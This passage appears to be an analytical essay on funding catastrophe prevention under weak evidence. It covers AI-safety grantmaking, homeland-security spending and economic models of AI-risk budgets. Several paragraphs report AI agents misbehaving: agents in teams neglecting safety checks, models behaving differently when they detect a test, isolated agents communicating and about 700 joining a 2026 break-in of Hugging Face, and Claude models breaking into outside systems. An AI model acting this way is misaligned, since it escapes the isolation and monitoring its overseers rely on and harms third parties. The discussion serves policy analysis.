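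The possibility of harm still affects how a funder should treat weak evidence. A mosquito net may go unused but is unlikely to increase malaria, whereas work on AI risk can make the risk worse. Campos and Schiff describe how Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute was one of the first to study the risk of extinction from AI, introduced the founders of DeepMind to the institute's main donor, Peter Thiel. Thiel became the first investor in DeepMind, which is now one of the leading AI developers. Anyone who thinks that faster AI development increases the risk should count that introduction as a harm. A funder's prior for the effects of untested AI grants should therefore include negative values.

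### What a trial requirement leaves out

Karnofsky himself became more willing to fund work without strong evidence. By 2016 he was leading Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and arguing for hits-based giving. The change was partial, since in 2011 he had already objected to trusting rough formulas and defended the use of intuition.

One good reason to relax the requirement is that the lack of a trial counts against a programme only if somebody would probably have run one. When a company sells a headache pill for 20 years without testing it, customers may suspect that the company expects a bad result. Nobody has run a trial of whether AI safety research prevents catastrophes because nobody could, so the lack of one gives funders no reason to change their estimate of whether the research works.

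A trial requirement also steers money towards problems that are easy to measure. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. A catastrophe with a 1% annual chance of killing 60 million people also kills 600,000 a year in expectation. A funder that requires trials will spend everything on malaria, even if nobody has paid for the cheapest precautions against the catastrophe. That could still be the right choice if the precautions probably don't work, but the funder will have made it without comparing the two options.

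Without trials, a funder needs another way to reject bad proposals. It can start by comparing the money available with the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that funders have $20 billion for AI risk and the total risk is 10%. If the money could remove all of that risk, each hundredth of a percentage point would cost $20 million, and a programme that achieves the same reduction for less is excellent value. The global health limit would allow up to $2 billion for that reduction, but funders who paid that much would use up their $20 billion after removing a tenth of a percentage point.

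A funder can also compare each proposal with something that could absorb more money, such as training more safety researchers, in the way GiveWell used to compare charities with cash. This method is easier, but it is less reliable for AI than for global health, because researchers have studied cash transfers heavily, while nobody has measured how much an extra safety researcher reduces the risk. Other funders count intermediate results such as published research, or score proposals against a checklist. These scores are a poor guide to value for money, because a grant that scores 8 may be a hundred times as valuable as one that scores 4.

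### How AI funders decide

Coefficient Giving publishes a number for its global health bar but not for its AI bar. Its *AI Program Update* (2025) promises to maintain "the same high bar" without giving a figure. Its page about cost-effectiveness says that its methods are most developed for global health and wellbeing.

*We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, January 2023) gives the most detailed public account of how Open Philanthropy set its bar for funding AI work. Open Philanthropy had paused most new commitments on AI, pandemics and related work after shares in Meta, the source of much of its money, fell and another large funder, FTX, collapsed. To set a new bar, staff ranked nearly all the grants from the previous 18 months by asking which of any two they would make if they could make only one. They then divided the list into tiers, worked out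 how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years, and set the bar so that the grants above it fitted that budget.

Grants in the top four tiers and some in the fifth qualified. By value, about 40% of the past grants were in the top four tiers and 70% were in the top five. Karnofsky estimated that roughly 55% would still qualify, and stressed that the other 45% had not been bad grants. He had also seen several attempts to estimate each grant's value per dollar directly, but did not trust any of them enough to overrule his informal judgement.

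This method sets a bar for funding but not for evidence. It directs money to the grants that staff think are best, but can't show whether even those reduce the risk, because staff could rank 140 useless grants as easily as 140 good ones. Outsiders also struggle to check the ranking. One reader asked Karnofsky to publish the tiers, since global health funders are open about which programmes meet their bar. Other readers worried that people would mistake a judgement about one grant for a judgement about a whole organisation.

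The bar does lead staff to turn work down. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that millions of dollars were available for one kind of AI work, but his team had found only a few projects good enough "despite years of searching".

Coefficient Giving has since tried to move faster. In 2025 its technical safety team invited proposals in several research areas, changed its approval process, and made more than 200 grants. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in its letter that the organisation has no single theory of how to make AI go well, so it spreads its money across work that looks useful in many possible futures. This limits the damage if one theory is wrong, but makes the results harder to interpret, because almost any outcome will fit one of the theories.

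Open Philanthropy staff make forecasts about their grants, which provide some check on their judgement. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) found these forecasts reasonably accurate overall, though events that staff had considered very unlikely, with an average probability of 6%, happened 12% of the time. But the person who made a prediction usually judged whether it had come true, and the scored predictions were not a random sample.

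Coefficient Giving's letter also presents MATS, a programme that trains people for careers in AI safety, as an example of how early bets can grow. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to the student project that became MATS. The first group had five fellows. MATS now runs several groups a year with about 100 people in each, and reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger discloses that his wife joined MATS's staff in December. The programme has clearly grown, but it accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants, and many people that talented and motivated might have found jobs in the field without it.

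### What experiments can test

Researchers can test parts of the problem, including how dangerous AI models are now. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or one that had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

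That is reassuring, but the trial could have missed a large effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled results from individual tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial needs about 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, and this one had fewer than 80 per group. Companies also released stronger models between the experiment and its publication, so by the time the results of such a trial are published, funders may need to know about a different model.

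The same design could test whether a model's safeguards work. Researchers could give one group of novices a model with safeguards and another group the same model without them, then compare how far each group gets. The result would be good evidence about the safeguards, though researchers would still have to estimate how many people will try to build a weapon.

Experiments on AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, are faster than trials on people and need no volunteers. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) investigated why a team of agents can behave less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, agents in teams checked their work less often than agents working alone, and they were more likely to ignore problems or leave them to others. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped, as did having a coordinator publish safety requirements, but group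 chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

Agent experiments largely avoid the problem of having only one Earth, because researchers can run the same task thousands of times. To detect that a safety measure cuts unsafe behaviour from 20% of runs to 15%, they need about 900 runs with the measure and 900 without it, by the usual formula. But 900 runs of one model are a little like 900 children in one village, in that they provide precise evidence about that model and less about others. To learn whether a measure works on AI in general, researchers have to repeat the test on many models, and they can't yet test the more capable ones that worry them most.

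Tests of AI also have a weakness that NASA's asteroid test did not, because an AI model may behave differently if it detects a test. A monitor that catches every unsafe action in the laboratory could therefore miss some in normal use. Researchers can reduce this problem by making tests more realistic, but they can't be sure they have removed it.

### What the 2026 break-ins are evidence of

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests.

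These incidents are strong evidence that AI agents can do serious things their developers did not intend, so a sceptical funder should now give a higher probability to some kinds of AI accident. They are weaker evidence about a catastrophe that kills billions, because someone still has to judge how far a break-in is from losing control of AI altogether.

The break-ins are not evidence that any grant worked. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that OpenAI asked Redwood Research, a safety organisation that Coefficient Giving helped to start, to help analyse the Hugging Face attack. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving's early bets on AI now look "quite prescient". They were prescient about the danger, and OpenAI's request suggests that Redwood has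 useful expertise. But to know what the $36 million achieved, we would need to know how the investigation would have gone without Redwood and whether its findings will prevent later attacks.

Critics could equally point out that the attacks happened after a decade of AI safety grants, but this is poor evidence that the grants failed, since there might have been more or worse attacks without them.

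If companies recorded incidents consistently, the records could be more useful for judging remedies. A company could randomly assign some of its tests to run under stricter isolation, then count how often agents try to get out and how often they succeed. Small break-ins happen often enough for such a comparison, and a remedy that can't prevent them is unlikely to prevent a catastrophe.

### Which AI safety work can meet an experimental standard?

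| Work | What an experiment can measure | What it can't measure |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and controlling AI agents | How often a measure prevents unsafe actions | Whether it will work on much more capable models |
| Safeguards against misuse | How much less people achieve with a protected model | How many people will attempt an attack |
| Training safety researchers | Whether the training changes people's careers | Whether their work makes a catastrophe less likely |
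| Policy advocacy | Whether a briefing changes officials' opinions | Whether a grant caused a law to pass, and whether the law reduces the risk |

Technical measures can often meet a high standard of evidence, as long as the funder asks whether a measure makes AI systems behave more safely rather than whether it prevents a catastrophe. Experiments on these measures cost little compared with a trial of mosquito nets, and Berger writes that better AI models have made this kind of research easier. A funder has little excuse for paying to expand a technical measure that nobody has tried to test. It should be more lenient with early research, because somebody has to invent a measure before anyone can test it.

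Field-building (training people and setting up organisations) is easier to test than its supporters' reliance on success stories suggests. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* reports more than 250 grants worth over $400 million from a fund that supports careers, research fellowships and other groundwork. A programme like MATS, which has far more good applicants than places, could choose by lottery among candidates near the cut-off. If 80% of those admitted and 60% of those turned away went on to work in AI safety, about 80 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

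Policy work is the hardest to test. Suppose a campaign raises the chance that a legislature passes an AI safety law from 10% to 15%, which would be a good result for a small grant. To detect that difference, a trial would need about 680 legislatures with the campaign and 680 without it, but the United States has only 50 state legislatures. Interviews with officials can help establish whether a campaign mattered, but they rarely show how much, as Hewlett found with New START.

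Requiring trials is therefore too strict for policy work. It is also too strict for field-building if the trial has to show a lower risk of catastrophe. The requirement would also distort the rest of a funder's AI programme. For example, the funder could pay researchers to develop a well-tested monitor for AI agents, but could not pay anyone to campaign for a law requiring companies to use it.

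## Is government spending on catastrophe prevention too loose?

Governments rarely reject protective programmes for lack of a trial, so they avoid the distortions that requiring one would cause. But they can still fund programmes without good reason to think they work, or spend the wrong amount, and a government can make either mistake or both. American spending on preventing terrorism after 2001 was probably far too high, and officials had little evidence about what it achieved. Evidence about how to reduce AI risk is also weak, but the government may be spending too little on it.

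### A trillion dollars of homeland security

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States spent about $25 billion a year on counterterrorism at home. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, estimated that a decade later it was spending $75 billion a year more. Federal agencies accounted for $50 billion of the increase, intelligence for $15 billion, and state and local governments for $10 billion. An earlier article by Mueller and Stewart (2011), *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, put the extra cost over the decade at more than $1 trillion, including $417 billion of indirect costs such as the time passengers lost in airport queues.

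To judge whether the money was well spent, they worked backwards from its cost:

attacks needed per year = yearly cost / (loss per attack × share of the risk removed)

In 2011 they assumed that the extra $75 billion removed 45% of the risk. If a typical attack would do $100 million of damage, the spending breaks even only if terrorists would otherwise carry out 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day. In 2014 they raised the share to 50% and compared attacks of different sizes. They also assessed the FBI separately. It spent about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism, and they credited it with removing 90% of the risk.

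| Type of attack | Assumed loss | Attacks needed to justify the extra $75 billion a year | Attacks needed to justify the FBI's $3 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing (2013) | $500 million | 300 a year | 6 or 7 a year |
| London bombings (2005) | $5 billion | 30 a year | 2 every 3 years |
| 9/11 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years | 1 every 60 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station, New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years | 1 every 1,500 years |

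The 50% figure is generous. Mueller and Stewart assume that older security measures and a more alert public had already removed 45% of the risk, so the new spending would have to have removed nearly all the rest. Passengers, rather than new government programmes, stopped the men who tried to blow up airliners with a shoe bomb in 2001 and an underwear bomb in 2009.

The actual threat looked much smaller than the level required in the table. In the 12 years after 9/11, there were 54 known cases of Islamist terrorists planning or committing violence in the United States. The attacks killed 19 people.

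Officials hardly tried to find out whether the spending was worthwhile, so they could not have known. In 2010, after studying the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for nearly two years, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, judged the department's methods for natural hazards close to the state of the art. But the committee found no DHS methods for terrorism that were good enough to support decisions. After an extensive search, Mueller and Stewart found only one published estimate of how much any DHS measure reduced the risk.

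DHS often ranked possible targets by giving up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 points for the likelihood of an attack, then adding the two scores. A target that nobody would attack could therefore score 80 out of 100, whereas multiplying the likelihood by the consequences would have given it zero.

### Did the spending deter attacks?

There may have been few attacks because the spending worked, but a quiet decade isn't enough to show whether it did. If terrorists would otherwise have carried out three attacks like 9/11 every four years, and all the security measures together prevented 95% of them, there would still have been a 64% chance of no such attack in 12 years.

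Mueller and Stewart's better argument is that there were few plots even in the months and years just after 9/11, before agencies had deployed most of the new measures. The longer record also supports them, since terrorists had never managed an attack on that scale before 2001, without any of the extra spending in place. Mueller and Stewart accept that security can protect particular places, since plotters have usually chosen army recruiting offices in cities over well-guarded bases. But terrorists who are deterred by security at one building can attack another that is unguarded.

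Some officials hinted at foiled plots that they couldn't disclose. Dana Priest, a *Washington Post* reporter, asked for examples, even in general terms, and got none. The officials may have had good reasons for secrecy, but police usually publicise their successes, and it would be odd if only the biggest plots stayed secret.

Larger attacks are harder to dismiss, because one nuclear bomb could do as much damage as 10,000 Boston bombings. Suppose, using invented figures, that without any counterterrorism the United States would suffer a nuclear attack every 300 years, an attack on the scale of 9/11 every ten years, one like the London bombing every year, and ten like the Boston bombing every year. The expected loss would be about $47 billion a year. If the extra spending prevents half of that loss, the benefit is about $23 billion a year, or 31 cents for each dollar spent.

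Someone who expects a nuclear attack every 33 years can justify the full $75 billion. But Mueller and Stewart point out that this person should want the government to concentrate on nuclear terrorism instead of spending tens of billions of dollars protecting buildings from ordinary bombs. Someone who fears that another attack would lead to an expensive war can also justify the spending, but it would be cheaper to avoid the war by not overreacting. After 9/11, the United States paid for both the security and the wars.

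People may also dread terrorism more than other causes of death. A study for DHS suggested valuing lives lost to terrorism at twice the usual figure. But deaths account for only $20 billion of the $200 billion loss from 9/11, so doubling their value raises the total by a tenth.

The analysis is over a decade old, and the 50% and 90% figures are assumptions. But the conclusion that the overall increase was too large holds even if those figures change a lot. Even if the extra spending had removed all of the risk, it would have been justified only if there would otherwise have been 15 attacks a year on the scale of the London bombings.

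Some of the measures were probably good value. The FBI's spending would pay for itself if it prevented one 9/11 every 60 years or so, which is plausible. Hardened cockpit doors also appear cost-effective. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's counterterrorism work, but Mueller and Stewart think they reduced the risk negligibly compared with the alternatives. If the government had asked for a rough estimate of each measure's effect, it could have kept the cockpit doors and questioned whether the scanners were worth the money.

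### The price of a year of life

Governments can spend badly even when the evidence is good. The classic study, *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995), collected published estimates for 587 American measures. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved.

| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
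|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxic substances | $2.8 million |
| All measures | $42,000 |

A follow-up described by the think tank NCPA covered 185 of these measures, on which the country was spending $21.4 billion a year to save 592,000 years of life. The average cost of about $36,000 per year of life was reasonable, but moving the same money to the most cost-effective measures could have saved 1,230,000 years, more than twice as many.

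Some of the measures in the list had not been implemented, so an extremely expensive entry isn't always an example of government waste. The studies are also about 30 years old, and controlling pollution is not always bad value. *Horseshoe theory meets cost benefit analysis horseshoe wins* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a news report about a rule on fine particles in the air. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had estimated that the rule could bring up to $77 in health benefits for every dollar of cost and prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032.

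The Trump administration considers such estimates doubtful, and the EPA now plans to stop counting the health benefits of reducing these particles and ozone, which is a strict standard rather than a loose one. Even if the true benefit were a fiftieth of the highest estimate, the rule would still return $1.54 for each dollar, so doubt about the estimate justifies lowering it but not setting it to zero.

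Departments still value life differently. *Resource allocation in public sector programmes*, a comparison published in 2023, looked at the official values that health, transport and environment departments in several countries place on a healthy life-year. In 13 of 15 comparisons the health value was far lower:

| Country | Health | Transport |
|---|---|---|
| England | £20,000 to £30,000 | £73,535 |
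| Netherlands | €20,000 | €52,777 |
| Canada | C$50,000 to C$100,000 | C$283,612 |
| New Zealand | NZ$33,306 | NZ$245,676 |

The table lists the values officials use, not what programmes cost, so it doesn't prove that transport departments overspend. But if New Zealand's transport and health departments follow their own rules, the country could approve a road improvement at seven times the price per healthy life-year that it would pay for a medicine. Some of the gap may be reasonable, because a health service has a fixed budget, while drivers mostly pay for road-safety rules themselves. But when both departments draw on the same taxes, the country could save more lives by moving money from transport to health.

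### How much should the United States spend on AI risk?

The opposite complaint is that governments spend far too little on catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley reached that conclusion by cost-benefit analysis, and Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk*, goes further for AI alone. Jones is an economist at Stanford, and his argument starts with a short calculation:

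1. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million.
2. Someone with a 1% chance of dying would therefore pay 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to remove that risk.
3. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, is about $85,000 per person, so the $100,000 is more than a full year's GDP.
4. If the danger will arrive in the next 20 years, people could pay about 5% of GDP a year to remove it.

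The first number is not very controversial. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives $8.5 million for the United States, which would reduce the $100,000 to $85,000. The second step is less reliable because it applies a value derived from small risks to a much larger risk.

Jones supports the calculation with a comparison to COVID-19. The disease posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP as people and businesses limited their activity. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

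The comparison shows that Americans will accept large economic losses when they fear for their lives. Jones acknowledges that it doesn't show 4% was the right amount, and the pandemic was much shorter than the decade or two of spending he has in mind. People could also see the virus killing their neighbours. They knew that staying at home would reduce their own chance of catching it, whereas nobody knows how much another billion dollars would reduce the risk from AI.

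### How well would the money work?

The answer depends on that missing number. For a rough estimate, Jones uses the formula:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a life measured in years of consumption, about 180. η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks η is plausibly at least 0.01. With a risk of 1%, the formula gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8% of GDP a year. If η were 0.001, it would give 0.18%.

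The full model assumes a 1% risk arriving in ten years, of which money could remove at most half. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
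| Money can remove at most 20% of the total risk | 5.9% |
| The total risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |

Spending on prevention falls both when the money buys little safety and when it is so effective that a smaller sum provides most of the protection.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount to spend was at least 1% of GDP a year in 65.1% of them and zero in 33.1%, and it averaged 8.1%. None of these figures counts future generations. The 65.1% depends on the ranges Jones chose for the assumptions, so it is not the probability that spending 1% of GDP is wise. For example, Jones treated spending a year's GDP as equally likely to remove any share of the removable risk from nothing to 99%, a range that no data support.

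The results are also hard to reconcile with the $100,000 calculation. At the baseline, Americans would spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $134,000 each, to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person. The equation for the best amount to spend appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost.

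If Americans pay for all ten years, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys only about 41 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. By a rough recalculation, some spending would be worthwhile in about one in six simulations instead of two in three. The summary of the published chapter repeats the claim that at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

Some government spending could still be worthwhile. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs about $8,500 per person. At $10 million per life, that breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.085 percentage points, which is about a twelfth of a 1% risk or less than a hundredth of the 10% risk that some researchers estimate.

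Spending billions is much easier to justify than spending hundreds of billions, because the first dollars probably do the most good in a field with few researchers. A programme of $10 billion a year for ten years would have to remove only about one part in 340 of a 1% risk to be worth its cost.

Other models assume that safety work is far more effective. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an AI company moves computing power from its customers to safety research, shifting more of it early on. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months' service, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the danger is greater. Gan describes these numbers as a scenario built from people's judgements of the risk, not as estimates. The two models' assumptions about effectiveness differ widely, so a government could learn more by funding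 research into what reduces the risk than by running another 10 million simulations.

### Ten per cent of consumption

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what it would be worth to remove the danger completely, which avoids the question of effectiveness. They imagine a 1% chance that advanced AI kills everyone as soon as it takes over, and a further 1% chance that humans can't correct it and it kills everyone 50 years later. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, forever, to eliminate both risks.

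Growiec and Prettner's 10% is a low estimate within their model. They assume that AI will make the economy grow by 5% to 40% a year if all goes well, so extinction would destroy a very rich future. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, people would give up about 25% of consumption. The 10% also depends on logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Growiec and Prettner think people are probably more averse to risk than this implies, in which case society would give up even more or not build the technology at all.

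The 10% is the most that society should pay for perfect safety, so it can't be used to set a government's spending on research that might achieve very little. If research could remove only a tenth of both risks, the 25% would fall to about 3%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is underinvesting on a "colossal" scale, but their result shows only that eliminating the risks would be enormously valuable. They would also need evidence that spending can achieve a reasonable part of that benefit.

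### Why can't a government judge catastrophes one at a time?

A society that would give up 40% of its consumption to prevent any one of three catastrophes can't give up 120% to prevent all three. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck worked out what it should do instead in a 2015 paper, "Averting Catastrophes". In their model, if people are fairly averse to risk, the government should choose the set of projects with the highest score:

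score = (1 + sum of the benefits) / product of (1 + cost) for each project

Benefits and costs here measure changes in well-being, not money. The benefits add up, but the costs multiply because each project makes people poorer, so paying for the next one reduces their well-being more. In an invented example, preventing catastrophe A has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, while preventing B or C has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25 each. Doing nothing scores 1.

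| Catastrophes prevented | Score |
|---|---|
| A only | 1.33 |
| B only, or C only | 1.28 |
| A and B, or A and C | 1.39 |
| A, B and C | 1.37 |
| B and C | 1.41 |

The projects to prevent catastrophes A, B and C each pass a cost-benefit test, and preventing A is the best choice if the government can prevent only one. However, it does best overall by preventing B and C but not A. City AM's *Avoiding armageddon* quotes Martin and Pindyck describing a case with the same pattern.

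They also applied their method to seven threats, including a severe virus, nuclear terrorism and floods. A government with lower aversion to risk should prevent all except climate catastrophe and earthquakes. One with higher aversion should prevent climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

Under a common assumption about risk aversion, A in the example would cost a third of everyone's consumption, and B and C a fifth each. The ordinary one-at-a-time test works well enough for a project as small as a $1.6 billion asteroid telescope, but Martin and Pindyck's warning matters for anyone who wants to spend 8% of GDP on AI and similar amounts on pandemics and nuclear war. Their model can also favour prevention, because a country that expects other disasters expects to be poorer, and poorer people suffer more from each further loss.

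### What governments spend now

Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts one per cent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones said in the interview that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

There is no reliable total for what governments spend on AI safety in 2026, but their initial funding was small. In 2023 Britain announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and in 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million for an American equivalent. Even if the US government now spent $1 billion a year, that would be about 0.003% of GDP. For comparison, Coefficient Giving gave $157 million for technical safety research in 2025, and the extra homeland security spending was $75 billion a year.

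Some advocates treat the gap as the amount of underspending. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), an online post about Jones's paper, argues that the field should have over 1,000 times as much money. That goes too far, because it takes the model's assumptions about effectiveness for granted. The field also can't absorb a thousandfold increase quickly, since training researchers takes years.

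A better reason to expect too little spending is that a company pays for all of its AI safety research, but its competitors can copy much of the result. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that companies therefore do too little exploratory research and that public grants are essential. It also suggests making AI developers buy insurance from a body that they or their insurers own jointly, which could pay for research that benefits them all. This argument implies that spending is too low but doesn't show by how much.

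The American government probably spends too little on AI safety. A programme of a few billion dollars a year would need to remove only a tiny part of a 1% risk to justify its cost, and it could test which remedies work before anyone decides whether to spend more. The models do not justify going straight to $310 billion.

### Remedies that don't need a trial

The cheapest improvement is to publish break-even figures. Before an agency funds a protection programme, it could state how many attacks or outbreaks the programme must prevent to justify its cost, and how large they would have to be. OMB set a precedent in 1992 when it published a ranking of 50 safety regulations by cost per life saved.

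Agencies don't always want to do cost-benefit analyses. The GAO asked DHS for a full one on scanning every shipping container bound for the United States, which Mueller and Stewart think a few analysts could have done within a year. DHS agreed that the study would be useful but said it would strain its resources too much. The GAO also called for a cost-benefit analysis of airport body scanners, which cost $1.2 billion a year, and Mueller and Stewart found no sign that DHS did one.

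An agency can make almost anything look worthwhile in a break-even analysis by assuming a terrible enough disaster, so it should publish a table of break-even figures for several sizes of disaster and several levels of effectiveness, as Mueller and Stewart did. The table would also help underfunded programmes by showing how little they have to achieve to break even.

Tests of components can then rule out some of the assumptions in the table. In 2015, news media reported that undercover DHS testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Screening that stops about 4% of weapons can't halve the risk unless it deters terrorists who don't know how bad it is. Such tests cost very little compared with the programme, but they only set an upper limit on its effect, because even a scanner that finds every bomb is useless if the terrorists would have attacked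 a railway station.

An expiry date forces politicians to reconsider a programme they started in a panic. This would have suited the spending after 9/11, when New York's mayor and many security experts expected dozens of similar attacks. But programmes often continue past their original expiry dates. After 9/11, Congress introduced a temporary scheme in which the government shares insurers' losses from terrorism, and has since extended it several times.

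Expiry dates can also end good programmes through neglect, because few voters notice when pandemic preparedness lapses. A sensible compromise is to require a new evaluation a year before the expiry date and temporarily continue funding at the existing level if Congress misses the deadline.

Independent reviewers can challenge assumptions that an agency has reasons not to question. Insurers provide one outside check. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism insurance on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year, which implies that insurers put the annual chance of an attack on it below one in 30,000. The premium probably understates the danger somewhat, because the government had agreed to bear part of the losses.

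Reviews achieve little if agencies can ignore them. In 2010, the National Research Council's committee told DHS that its terrorism analysis was inadequate, and Mueller and Stewart found no media coverage of the report. Congress could make such reviews harder to ignore by refusing to increase an agency's budget until the agency has publicly answered each criticism.
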